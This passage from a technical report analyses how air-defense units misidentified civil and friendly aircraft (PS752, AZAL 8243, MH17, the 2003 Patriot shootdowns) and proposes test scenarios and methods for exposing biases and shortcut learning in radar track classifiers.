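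The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) states that the operator fired again because the target kept flying. By then the aircraft's transponder and ADS-B signals had stopped. Missile experts told the Canadian analysts that the operator could probably have stopped a missile in flight by ending its radar guidance. A correction up to 17 seconds after the first launch might therefore still have saved the aircraft.

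### How the airliner seemed to come from Iraq

The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran reported a misalignment of 107 degrees in 2020, and the final report revised it to 105. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Board of Iran's *بررسی سانحه پرواز PS752* (2021), the Persian text of the final report, gives a margin of 2 degrees either way, so the two figures are compatible. The table uses the earlier figure because the published bearings correspond to it.

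| | True value | Operator's display |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the unit to the aircraft | 143° (southeast) | 250° (west-southwest) |
| Aircraft's course | 309° (northwest) | 56° (northeast) |
| Angle between its course and a line straight to the unit | 14° | 14° |
| Distance, speed and altitude | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Janes noticed that the 2020 report gives the displayed course as 52 degrees in its text but 56 on its map. Adding 107 to 309 and subtracting 360 gives 56, so the text is probably wrong.

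The misalignment shifted every aircraft's bearing from the unit clockwise by 107 degrees. Flight 752 was flying roughly toward the unit from the direction of the airport. With the error, it still appeared to be approaching, but from the direction of Iraq, where the unit's crew expected an attack to come from.

The display should still have shown that the aircraft was climbing, which an incoming cruise missile would not do. Experts told the Canadian analysts that misalignment would not affect the altitude or speed readings, though they did not know how precisely this unit displayed altitude. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian military IFF may use a different radio band from civil transponders, and it is unclear whether the unit had a working interrogator. This type of vehicle also has a camera, but it may have been of little use in the dark.

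To reproduce this case, testers should rotate every bearing, not just the airliner's, so that all departures from the airport seem to start from the same empty area to the southwest.

### What Canada disputes

Iran's investigators described a chain of four errors: the misalignment, the failed message, the wrong classification and the launch without an order. They did not investigate the military causes of these errors. The Canadian analysts objected that this account blamed one operator and ignored the people who should have supervised him.

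They agreed that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat, found nothing to contradict the claim that he lacked permission to fire, and found no evidence of premeditation.

Much of the argument about command depends on whether the unit was on standby from 4:54 to 6:07. Four airliners left the airport in that period. If the unit's radar was on, each would have appeared to come from the wrong direction, and the operator should have asked his superiors about them. His superiors would then have had several chances to notice the fault. If the radar was off, Flight 752 was the first departure that the misaligned unit could have detected.

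The Canadian analysts found the standby claim hard to believe for a force on its highest alert. They also noted that such a vehicle does not normally need realignment after driving 100 meters. Both objections are reasonable, but they are based on how such units usually work, and the analysts also used classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

According to Iran's account, the flight's delay also mattered, because if the plane had left earlier, it would have passed before the unit switched on its radar. FlightGlobal reported that Iran's investigators did not appear to have analyzed this.

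The two sides also disagree about the failed message. Iranian officials suggested that jamming or an overloaded network caused the failure. The Canadian analysts found no evidence of jamming and thought an overload was more likely, if the outage happened at all. An overload should have affected other units as well, and Iran did not explain why there was no backup channel.

Testers can inject the misalignment and the failed message, but they should measure the wrong classification and the unauthorized launch as responses. If they script all four, the airliner will be shot down in every run and they will learn nothing about the crew. Iran's judicial investigators also made a live reconstruction, placing air-defense systems in similar positions and flying similar flights past them, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Board of Iran, which used the results to check some of its findings.

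In May 2021, an Ontario judge found in a civil suit that the launches were intentional and an act of terrorism. Iran did not defend the suit, so the judge heard only one side, and the Canadian analysts' finding a month later is better evidence about what the operator believed. An Iranian military court convicted ten people in 2023 and gave the unit's commander the longest sentence. In 2024, another Ontario judge ruled that the airline had failed to prove that it was not negligent in letting the flight depart.

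### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

The air defense crew that shot down Flight 752 was expecting a raid. On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 flew from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, during an actual raid by Ukrainian drones.

The Embraer 190 lost its GPS signals in Russian airspace. Bad weather prevented a second approach to Grozny, and the captain decided to return to Baku. The cockpit recorder then picked up two sounds from outside the aircraft, 24 seconds apart, and all three hydraulic systems failed. These details come from Kazakhstan's preliminary report, which Trend summarizes in *Ramzan Kadyrov reiterates condolences over Baku–Grozny aircraft crash*. The cabin began to lose pressure seven seconds after the main flight controls failed, according to Orda.kz's *AZAL Plane Crash*. The crew flew the aircraft across the Caspian Sea, and it crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan,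 killing 38 people.

The timing of the emergency airspace closure, which Russia calls "Carpet", is especially useful to testers. The aircraft's flight controls failed at 05:13:32 UTC, and a liaison officer told controllers in Grozny about Carpet at 05:21:42, more than eight minutes later. According to DW, the head of Russia's civil aviation authority said that Carpet was in force before the crash. That can be true even if the closure came after the controls failed, because the damaged aircraft flew for more than an hour before it crashed. The military may also have ordered the closure well before anyone told the controllers.

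Kazakhstan's latest official findings are in an interim report from December 2025. Investigators concluded that warhead fragments had probably caused the damage, but could not establish where the warhead came from, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Crash Near Aktau* (2025). In a joint statement in April 2026, Russia and Azerbaijan attributed the crash to an unintentional action by an air-defense system in Russian airspace, as reported in Lada.kz's *Россия и Азербайджан поставили точку в деле о крушении самолета AZAL* (2026). In May, Kazakhstan's transport ministry said its commission was still working, according to 1news.az's *Astana continues investigation into AZAL crash*.

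The joint statement makes Russian responsibility nearly certain, but "unintentional" could describe two failures. The crew may have mistaken the airliner for a drone, or it may have fired at a real drone and the missile may have homed in on the airliner instead, as happened with Flight 1812. Better identification would help only in the first case. Testers can test for both failures by flying an airliner a few kilometers from a drone and recording what the crew fires at and what else the missile could reach.

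### A combined scenario

The scenario proposed below uses faults taken from these cases. It assumes an airport with 30 flights an hour, each of which spends 15 minutes within range of the battery. The attack lasts half an hour and the alert two hours.

| Minutes | Attack | Civil traffic | Orders and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 to 0 | None | Normal, with one departure running 40 minutes late | Headquarters warns of cruise missiles; the battery moves and restarts |
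| 0 to 8 | Drones and cruise missiles approach | Airliners keep taking off and landing | Headquarters closes the airspace, but controllers have not heard |
| 8 to 30 | More attackers come from another direction | Departures stop; arrivals turn away, except one that is short of fuel | The battery's queries wait in a queue, and some never arrive |
| 30 to 120 | None | A medical flight and a few late diversions | The battery stays on alert and receives two false warnings |
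| 120 to 140 | One late cruise missile in half of the runs | The airport reopens | Controllers get the all-clear at minute 120 and the battery at minute 130 |

The quiet period is essential because Flight 752 took off more than four hours after Iran's own attack, when no American strike was under way. The false warnings also have a precedent, since an Iranian general said the air-defense network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night. The late missile keeps the crew from learning that it is always safe to hold fire after the main attack.

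Testers should also run the traffic alone, the attack alone, and the traffic under an alert with no attack. If a battery fires at no airliners on a quiet day but fires at some during an alert with no attack, the expectation of an attack is a likely cause. If it fires at airliners only during an attack, workload or delayed messages are more likely causes.

Within the combined runs, testers can vary these conditions:

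- The delay before controllers learn of the closure: none, 8 minutes, 30 minutes or 3 hours. The last is realistic, because Iranian controllers stopped using the four western routes about three hours after the missile launches.
- The battery's alignment, correct or 105 degrees off, with its radar on for either five minutes or an hour before the first airliner appears.
- Whether messages fail for one battery or for all of them, and whether a backup channel works.
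- Who may fire: the battery alone, or only with permission from above.
- GNSS interference, on or off, since Flight 8243 lost its GPS signals during a drone attack.

Testers should record every decision to fire at a benign aircraft and every attacker that gets through. They should also record how long the crew waited for an answer, what evidence was on the display, and how many airliners passed before anyone noticed the misalignment. After a mistaken launch, they should note whether the crew stops the missile in flight or fires again. They should score the coordination center too, since a battery that fires after three unanswered calls has a different fault from one that never calls.

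The test should also include civil controllers. Controllers in Tehran apparently learned about the missiles from the pilot of another airliner, who saw them while descending toward the airport. If the person playing the controller knows the script, the diversions will start too early and look too orderly.

### Closing the airspace or identifying aircraft better

Closing the right area of airspace early enough protects airliners even when a battery is misaligned and out of contact and its crew is certain that it is under attack. No improvement in identification can provide that protection.

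An airspace closure can cover too little to protect airliners, as it did for Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile destroyed the Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. Ukraine had closed the airspace there up to 32,000 feet, and the airliner was flying at 33,000. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close all of it. Iran made a similar mistake in 2020 when it cleared the routes near Iraq but left Tehran open. Each government based its restrictions on the threat it expected and did not allow for the weapon that shot down the airliner.

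The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, has guidance for such cases. Its definition of a conflict zone, quoted by Global Affairs Canada, includes airspace over areas where armed forces are "in a heightened state of military alert or tension" that might endanger civil aircraft, so airspace can qualify before any attack. Under the guidance, governments should also announce hazards early enough for airlines to plan routes around them. Airlines must assess the risk too, but only the government knows where its missile units are.

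Iran issued no warning about the airspace around Tehran. The American aviation authority barred American airlines from it at 3:40 a.m., two and a half hours before Flight 752 took off, but Ukraine was not on the notice's distribution list.

The scenario provides an estimate of the effect of closing the airspace late. When the alert begins, 7 or 8 airliners are already in range, and 60 more arrive over the next two hours if the airspace stays open. The last column assumes that aircraft caught by a closure are three times as likely to be misidentified, because they turn, hold and leave their routes.

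| When controllers close the airspace | Airliners exposed during the alert | Risk compared with no closure | Risk if exposed aircraft are three times as easy to misidentify |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 15 minutes before the alert | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 minutes after it begins | 11.5 | 17% | 51% |
| 30 minutes after it begins | 22.5 | 33% | 100% |
| Never | 67.5 | 100% | Does not apply |

Closing the airspace early is better than any realistic improvement in identification. With a delay of 8 minutes and the higher risk, closure helps about as much as halving the battery's error rate, but with a delay of 30 minutes it might not help at all. The factor of three is an assumption, and testers could measure the actual factor by comparing how often a battery misidentifies diverting and ordinary airliners.

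Closing airspace is also disruptive. On 23 June 2025, Qatar closed its airspace shortly before Iran fired missiles at an American air base there. Qatar Airways' chief executive later wrote that more than 90 of its flights to Doha, with over 20,000 passengers, had to divert. That closure lasted a few hours and came with some advance warning. Governments are less willing to stop traffic for weeks. Many airliners kept flying in the Gulf during the war of 2026, as shown by the thousands of flights that reported spoofing there in March.

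Closing airspace can also make the remaining aircraft less safe. A crew that believes every airliner has gone has more reason to treat a late diversion or a medical flight as an attacker. The crew of the Gettysburg treated friendly aircraft this way when it thought they had all landed. Closing airspace to civil traffic also does not protect friendly military aircraft, such as the F-15Es lost over Kuwait.

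Governments should therefore close the airspace when they expect an attack, and especially before they launch one themselves, because they then know the time in advance. Iran knew when its own attack would start on 8 January 2020. Better identification matters most in surprise attacks, in fighting that lasts too long for a full closure, and for the few aircraft still in the air after the airspace closes.

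## Learned track classifiers and unequal data

One way to improve identification is to train software on examples of airliners and attackers instead of writing the classification rules by hand. A learned classifier can find useful combinations of cues that the rule writers missed. It can also pick up accidental differences between the two sets of examples, which differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the aircraft.

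### How a classifier learns from tracks

Engineers start with tracks whose correct labels they know. For each track, they calculate features such as speed, altitude, turn rate, radar echo strength and whether a transponder replied. The classifier is a formula that uses many adjustable numbers to turn these features into a score for each class. During training, the software scores a batch of tracks, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this thousands of times.

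For a new track, the classifier might output 0.90 for airliner, 0.07 for military transport and 0.03 for fighter. The scores add up to 1, but engineers can read them as probabilities only after checking that about 90 percent of the tracks scored 0.90 for airliner are airliners. A threshold then turns the scores into a label.

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a typical classifier meant for a fighter aircraft's computer. The classifier sorts aircraft into eight types by speed, acceleration, altitude, turn rate and radar cross-section, without transponder data. Three models score each second of a track, and the software combines their scores with those from earlier seconds.

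Longer observation usually improves classification, but a battery usually has data from only part of one flight. *Classi-Fly*, the study that inferred aircraft types from OpenSky data, summarized up to 50 flights by each aircraft. It reached 88 percent accuracy for aircraft with 50 flights, but only 61 percent when it set no minimum number of flights.

### Plentiful airliners and scarce attackers

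Civil tracks are easy to collect. *V2TATC* (2026) uses almost 8.7 million position reports from the San Francisco Bay Area alone. These tracks need little labeling, because each broadcast includes an identity that researchers can look up in a registry. The great majority show ordinary flights.

Nobody has published a comparable archive of attackers. Bhutia and colleagues write that earlier military studies used private simulated data and did not explain how they made it. *Classi-Fly* includes 921 real fighters, but they were flying in peacetime and broadcasting their positions, and an attacker would probably not broadcast its position.

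This difference in the data can cause four separate problems.

| Problem | Example | Does more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance: one class far outnumbers the other | With 4,000 airliners and one attacker, a model that labels everything benign is right 99.975% of the time | Yes, if it includes more attackers |
| Label bias: wrong or missing labels are concentrated in certain aircraft | Researchers leave out aircraft that they cannot find in a registry | No |
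| Domain shift: the data in service differ from the training data | Engineers train the model on one radar's tracks and install it on another radar | No |
| Shortcut learning: the model relies on a cue that matches the label only in the training data | Every attacker in the training data flies over the same test range | No, because the cue looks even more reliable |

Label bias can affect many aircraft. *Classi-Fly* cites an estimate that about 15 percent of aircraft with transponders are missing from public data. Some are sensitive state aircraft and others are newly registered, so leaving them out removes some of the benign aircraft that are hardest to recognize. Records of past engagements may also contain wrong labels, such as a balloon listed as a drone.

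### Learning to detect the simulator

If every civil track in the training data is a recording and every hostile track comes from a simulator, any trace of the simulator predicts the label perfectly. For example, aircraft commonly broadcast their altitude in steps of 25 feet, while a simple simulator produces smooth altitudes. A model could use the steps to separate the two classes without learning anything about how attackers fly. It would also score almost 100 percent on a test set built the same way.

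In service, such a model could endanger an airliner whose transponder has failed, because the battery's radar would measure the airliner's height directly, without the 25-foot steps, and the track would resemble those of the simulated attackers. If a model had instead learned that recorded tracks are noisy and simulated ones are clean, it would label real attackers benign, because their tracks are noisy too. This model would get a perfect score on a test that used only recorded airliners.

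The public evidence for this kind of failure comes from related fields. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews studies that used a standard set of radar images of military vehicles. In this set, the ground behind the vehicles reveals their type. One network scored over 40 percent when it received only the background. Another network's score fell from 98 percent to 33 percent when researchers removed the background, and to 27 percent when they hid the vehicle instead.

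Simulators also seem to leave traces that are common to different subjects. In *Premonition* (2024), classifiers trained to tell real pictures from computer-generated ones could also do so for subjects absent from their training data, such as food after training on birds and plants. Pictures contain far more detail than tracks, so this is only indirect evidence about air defense.

Testers can check for a shortcut by changing only the suspected cue, as *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) does with images. For tracks, they could round the simulated attackers' altitudes to the nearest 25 feet. If the "hostile" scores drop sharply, the model was relying on the smooth altitudes. This method works only for cues that someone suspects.

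Simulating both classes removes the shortcut but leaves the domain shift between simulated and measured data. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reviews attempts to train on simulated radar images and test on measured ones. One attempt scored 65 percent and another almost 71. These results can depend on how closely the simulation matches the test images. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) criticizes a popular simulated set in which the vehicles' shapes and positions match the measured images unrealistically well. With a less closely matched set, published methods reached at most 54 percent. Engineers cannot expect a close match when they simulate an enemy aircraft they have never measured.

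### Precision when attackers are rare

Suppose a classifier labels 99 percent of attackers hostile and correctly rejects 99.9 percent of benign aircraft. Let r be the share of attackers it detects, f the share of benign aircraft it wrongly labels hostile, and k the number of benign tracks per hostile one. Its precision, the share of "hostile" labels that are correct, is then:

precision = r / (r + kf)

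| Benign tracks per hostile track | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 20% |

With 4,000 airliners for every attacker, the classifier labels about four airliners hostile for every attacker it detects. A site that 500 airliners pass each day would have this ratio if one attacker came every eight days. Firing on a "hostile" label alone would usually mean firing at an airliner. The label would still be useful for deciding which tracks to check, because it raises the chance that a track is hostile from 0.025 percent to about 20 percent.

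To reach 90 percent precision at this ratio, the classifier could mislabel only about 1 in 36,000 benign aircraft. Under the 3/n rule, testers would need about 109,000 independent benign encounters without an error to show an error rate that low.

Many public datasets have an unrealistic mix. *LAT-BirdDrone*, for example, contains 350 bird tracks and 315 drone tracks. At a real site, birds may outnumber drones by hundreds to one.

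A model trained on balanced data also produces "hostile" scores that are far too high for ordinary traffic. Engineers can correct them using odds:

corrected odds = model's odds × (hostile-to-benign ratio in service) / (hostile-to-benign ratio in training)

A hostile score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If the training data were balanced but there are 4,000 benign tracks per hostile one in service, the corrected odds are 99 to 4,000, a probability of about 2.4 percent. If there are only 10 benign tracks per hostile one during a raid, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 91 percent. An airliner that looks slightly odd could therefore be reclassified from harmless to hostile because someone changed the expected number of attackers, even though its track stayed the same. Testers should run the same airliners at several ratios of benign to hostile tracks.

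The correction assumes that the original scores are accurate probabilities and that the tracks in each class look the same in service as in training. It cannot fix biased labels, domain shift or a classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

### What recent studies tested

*Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses tracks from a real military radar. *AirGuard* (2026) uses simulated radar echoes from drones and birds. The table compares these studies with that of Bhutia and colleagues.

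| Study | Data | Training and test split | Errors on benign objects | New sites, sensors or types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | 9,949 measured tracks of drones and birds | Official split: 9,338 for training, 611 for testing | Labeled 3.15% of birds as drones | No new site or sensor reported |
| *AirGuard* | 237,600 images from 3,600 simulated flights | 80% training, 10% validation, 10% testing | Labeled 0.3–1.4% of birds as drones, depending on species | Labeled up to 12% of birds of an unseen species as drones |
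| Bhutia and colleagues | 4,000 simulated tracks, 500 for each type | 70% training, 10% validation, 20% testing | Often confused airliners with bombers | None, but added noise to the test data |

Tong and colleagues' test is the most realistic of the three, but small. Their published rates imply it contained 40 drones and 571 birds. The classifier found 32 of the drones and labeled 18 birds as drones, for a precision of 64 percent. With only 40 drones, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 64 to 91 percent. If there were 1,000 birds per drone, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2.5 percent.

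To make up for a lack of drone tracks, they added 1,000 generated ones to the training data. The detection rate rose from 75 to 80 percent, and the share of birds labeled as drones fell from 3.68 to 3.15 percent. That is two more drones detected and three fewer birds mislabeled, which could easily be chance. They left out another 6,000 generated tracks because training on too many could teach the model the generator's quirks.

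The features also included each track's direction from the radar. If the drone pilots always took off from the same field, direction alone would help identify their drones. A test at a second site would reveal this.

*AirGuard* shows that a classifier's accuracy depends heavily on which types its training data include. The classifier averaged about 99 percent accuracy after training on all six drone types and nine bird species. After training on only crows, eagles and two four-rotor drones, it recognized 67 percent of the images of a six-rotor drone. It recognized 4.5 percent of the images of a much larger eight-rotor aircraft and labeled the rest as birds. It also labeled about 12 percent of kingfishers and parrots as drones, compared with under 1.5 percent after full training.

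Bhutia and colleagues report 88 percent accuracy, but their simulated airliners fly at only 75 to 105 meters per second, which is typical of a landing approach. A real airliner cruises at about 240 meters per second. In the training data, only missiles, fighters and military helicopters could fly that fast, since the bombers had the same speed limits as the airliners. The classifier might therefore mistake a cruising airliner for a military aircraft, and a test set with the same speed limits cannot reveal this error.

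### When one flight appears in both sets

Leakage occurs when the training data contains information about the test set that would not be available in service. Suppose engineers cut each flight into one-minute pieces and divide the pieces at random between training and testing. Most test pieces will then have neighbors from the same flight in the training data, with the same altitude, wind and radar errors. The model can score well by recognizing the flight, which will not help it classify a new one.

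Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured this effect in a public set of drone radio signals. The classifier had to tell two drone models apart, with only four independent recordings of each. When Shulman divided short segments at random between training and testing, it scored 0.74 on a standard measure that combines precision and recall. When he held out whole recordings for testing, the score fell to 0.46, no better than guessing.

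A model can easily memorize a small set of recordings. If there are no more recordings than features, even a linear classifier can almost always match each recording to its label, whatever the labels are. In one of Shulman's simulations, the best possible accuracy on new recordings was about 65 percent. A random split gave 100 percent, while holding out whole recordings gave about 50 percent. Cutting the recordings into more pieces would not have helped, because pieces of the same recording are not independent.

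*AirGuard* may have this problem too. It made 66 noisy copies of each simulated flight and does not state whether it kept all copies of a flight in the same set, training or test. If it divided the copies at random, almost every test image had a near-duplicate in the training data.

Holding out whole days of traffic, as in checks of generated flights, prevents this kind of leakage. Data from both classes should be held out in groups. *EchoHawk* (2026), a study of drone sounds, warns that grouping only the drone recordings still lets background sounds leak. Testers of an air defense should therefore also keep all variants of one scripted attack together, in either the training set or the test set. Choosing features or scaling the data with the test set included also causes leakage, which *A Classification Recognition Method of UAVs and Birds* avoids by using only the training data for both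 steps.

### Building a test set that exposes these faults

The test sets below are proposals. Each one targets a particular weakness, and none can replace recordings of real attackers.

| Test set | What it can reveal | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners with their transponder data removed | Whether the model treats a missing reply as proof of hostility | How often transponders fail, or how the same failure affects the rest of the aircraft |
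| Odd but innocent flights, such as diversions and emergency descents | Whether the model treats "unusual" as "hostile" | How it handles kinds of odd flight that nobody collected |
| Simulated civil tracks beside simulated hostile ones | Whether the model detects the simulator | How it performs on real tracks |
| Traffic from a new region or another radar | Whether it has learned local routes or one sensor's errors | How it performs in a third region, or against real attackers in any region |
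| Any of these sets, with an option to abstain | Whether the model can recognize weak evidence | What the crew or the firing rules will do with an "unknown" track |

Removing transponder data from a track takes more than deleting a column. If the remaining positions come from ADS-B, they are much more accurate than a radar's, and the model might recognize the track as civil for that reason. Testers should replace these positions with simulated or measured radar detections.

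The simulated civil tracks should come from the same simulator as the attackers. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a similar design. It adds an artificial mark mostly to images of one class during training, then distributes the mark evenly across both classes in the test. If an air-defense classifier labels 0.1 percent of recorded airliners hostile but 40 percent of simulated ones, it is probably responding to features of the simulator. The simulated airliners might also fly unrealistically, so testers would have to check that before drawing this conclusion.

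Recorded tracks of military aircraft would complete the comparison. Friendly fighters can fly attack profiles on a training range, and the battery's own radar can record them alongside airliners. Both classes would then contain recorded tracks instead of simulated ones, but an enemy may use other aircraft and tactics.

A classifier may abstain because the evidence fits several known types equally well or because the track does not resemble any of them. Ordinary scores handle only the first case, because they must add up to 1 even for a type that was not in the training data. This is how a large eight-rotor aircraft could be labeled a bird in *AirGuard*. *Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition* (2024) addresses the second case by measuring how closely an image resembles known aircraft and flagging it as new if the match is too poor.

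Bhutia and colleagues let their software abstain partially by answering "bomber or airliner" when it cannot separate the two. Their scoring counts this answer as correct for either aircraft, which may be fair for measuring the classifier but reveals little about an airliner's safety. The software treats the joint label as a medium threat, and a medium threat that flies toward the defender can count as hostile. An airliner with this label could therefore be labeled hostile simply because of its course.

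Test reports should count abstentions separately for airliners and attackers. Suppose a classifier labels four of 4,000 airliners hostile when it must always choose, but only one when it may abstain. If it returns "unknown" for 120 airliners, the crew has 120 more tracks to check, and during a raid those checks could be delayed for minutes. If it also abstains on half of the attackers, much of the apparent gain in safety comes from withholding labels.

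## Automatic engagement rules and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Handwritten rules avoid some of the problems of learned classifiers because engineers can read exactly why a track received its label. But a rule can work as intended and still select a friendly aircraft as a target, as happened with a British Tornado in 2003. Ten days later, a false missile track led to the shootdown of an American F/A-18.

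### From a rule to a launch

Engagement doctrine is made up of doctrine statements, which are essentially if-then rules. The "if" part lists the conditions a track must meet, such as a minimum speed, a band of altitudes, a heading toward the defended place, a position inside a set zone and no valid IFF reply. The "then" part gives the action, which may be to label the track, recommend a launch or fire. One rule can also trigger another. For example, a track that one rule labels as a missile may then meet the conditions of a rule for firing at missiles.

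Aegis can automatically classify targets and match them with weapons, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. The US Navy publishes little about Aegis doctrine statements. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification that is not specific to Aegis, calls for a description of how people manually enter doctrine to adjust and select a combat system's automated reactions. Whoever enters these rules therefore makes part of the decision to fire, perhaps days before the track appears.

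The public record on Patriot is fuller, largely because of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the system for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps with the engagement but cannot fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode gives the crew few points at which to influence the computer's decision, though an operator can still abort a missile in flight.

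### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. With about one minute to decide, they interrogated the track, got no reply and fired in self-defense. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks, fired at a range of 25 kilometers and had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

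The inquiry found that the classification criteria were far too broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it started to descend. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) suggests the criteria were broad because armies deploy Patriot worldwide and want it to recognize many kinds of missile.

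The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, and investigators found no firm evidence that it had answered any IFF query during the mission. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but if the whole transponder had lost power, it would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

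The lack of communications was probably more important. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply.

Waiting to fire might also have saved the aircraft. The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on recognizing false alarms.

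British and US investigators both found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement. US Central Command found no negligence and described the shootdown as "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

It is less clear whether the Tornado was on its proper route. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the aircraft reportedly did not return through the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The British inquiry, which had the Tornado's data recorder, found that the aircraft had followed the published procedures for speed and height. The inquiry's public summary does not cover whether it was in the cleared zone, so both accounts could be correct.

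### The F-16

The next day, 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. FlightGlobal and *Machine Failing* date the incident to 25 March, but 24 March is more likely because Fox News reported it at the time and quoted Central Command.

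Government Executive reports that the Patriot crew left the system running automatically while they took cover, and that it misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the console to correct the error. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the radar lock on the F-16 as preparation for a launch, but no public finding establishes whether the battery would have fired.

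Testers who count only launches would miss this incident. A pilot who detects a radar lock may be unable to tell that the radar is friendly, and has good reason to shoot first. Testers should therefore also record every time the system locks on to a benign aircraft.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before launch. According to Hawley, units left Patriot in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

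On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that carries its own radar seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no missile at the predicted location, and the interceptor homed in on an F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

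Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars close to each other could create false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, had suggested a similar explanation in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). He also suspected a fault in how the interceptors lock on to targets, because he believed two of them had turned toward aircraft far from the expected path.

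Central Command instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command center had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The published summary gives no reason for the mistake but says that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley believes that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that they probably didn't know they had fired at an aircraft. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch, which Hawley attributes to hindsight bias.

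Public evidence does not show whether the operators misclassified the F/A-18 or fired at a false track some distance from it, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Better classification might have saved the aircraft in the first case, but even perfect classification of it would not have helped in the second. Testers should therefore place a false missile track directly on a friendly aircraft in some runs and several kilometers away in others.

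### Rules designed for a heavier attack

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no general air-defense role. Over 30 days, it engaged nine ballistic missiles, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, or more than 4,000 for each missile. The board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions.

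Two of the Patriot units' 11 engagements (18 percent) were mistaken firings at friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent because it also counts the F-16 incident.

The same rules would look much better in a heavy attack. Suppose 100 missiles arrive while 500 friendly aircraft are flying. At the 2003 rate of one wrongful firing per 20,500 flights, the expected number of wrongful firings is about 0.02, compared with 100 correct targets. The real number might be higher, since battle damage and confusion make friendly aircraft harder to recognize. Delay would also be more dangerous, because a crew that stops to check each track could let missiles through.

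The origin of automatic mode helps explain the mismatch. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, where there are many more aircraft and ambiguous tracks. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles because the engagements were too fast and complex for people to control step by step. Hawley writes that the apparent success led the Army to trust the mode too much, despite unconfirmed reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

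### A fighter just inside the limits

The following rule is invented and much simpler than a real one. It applies to a track that meets all five conditions at once.

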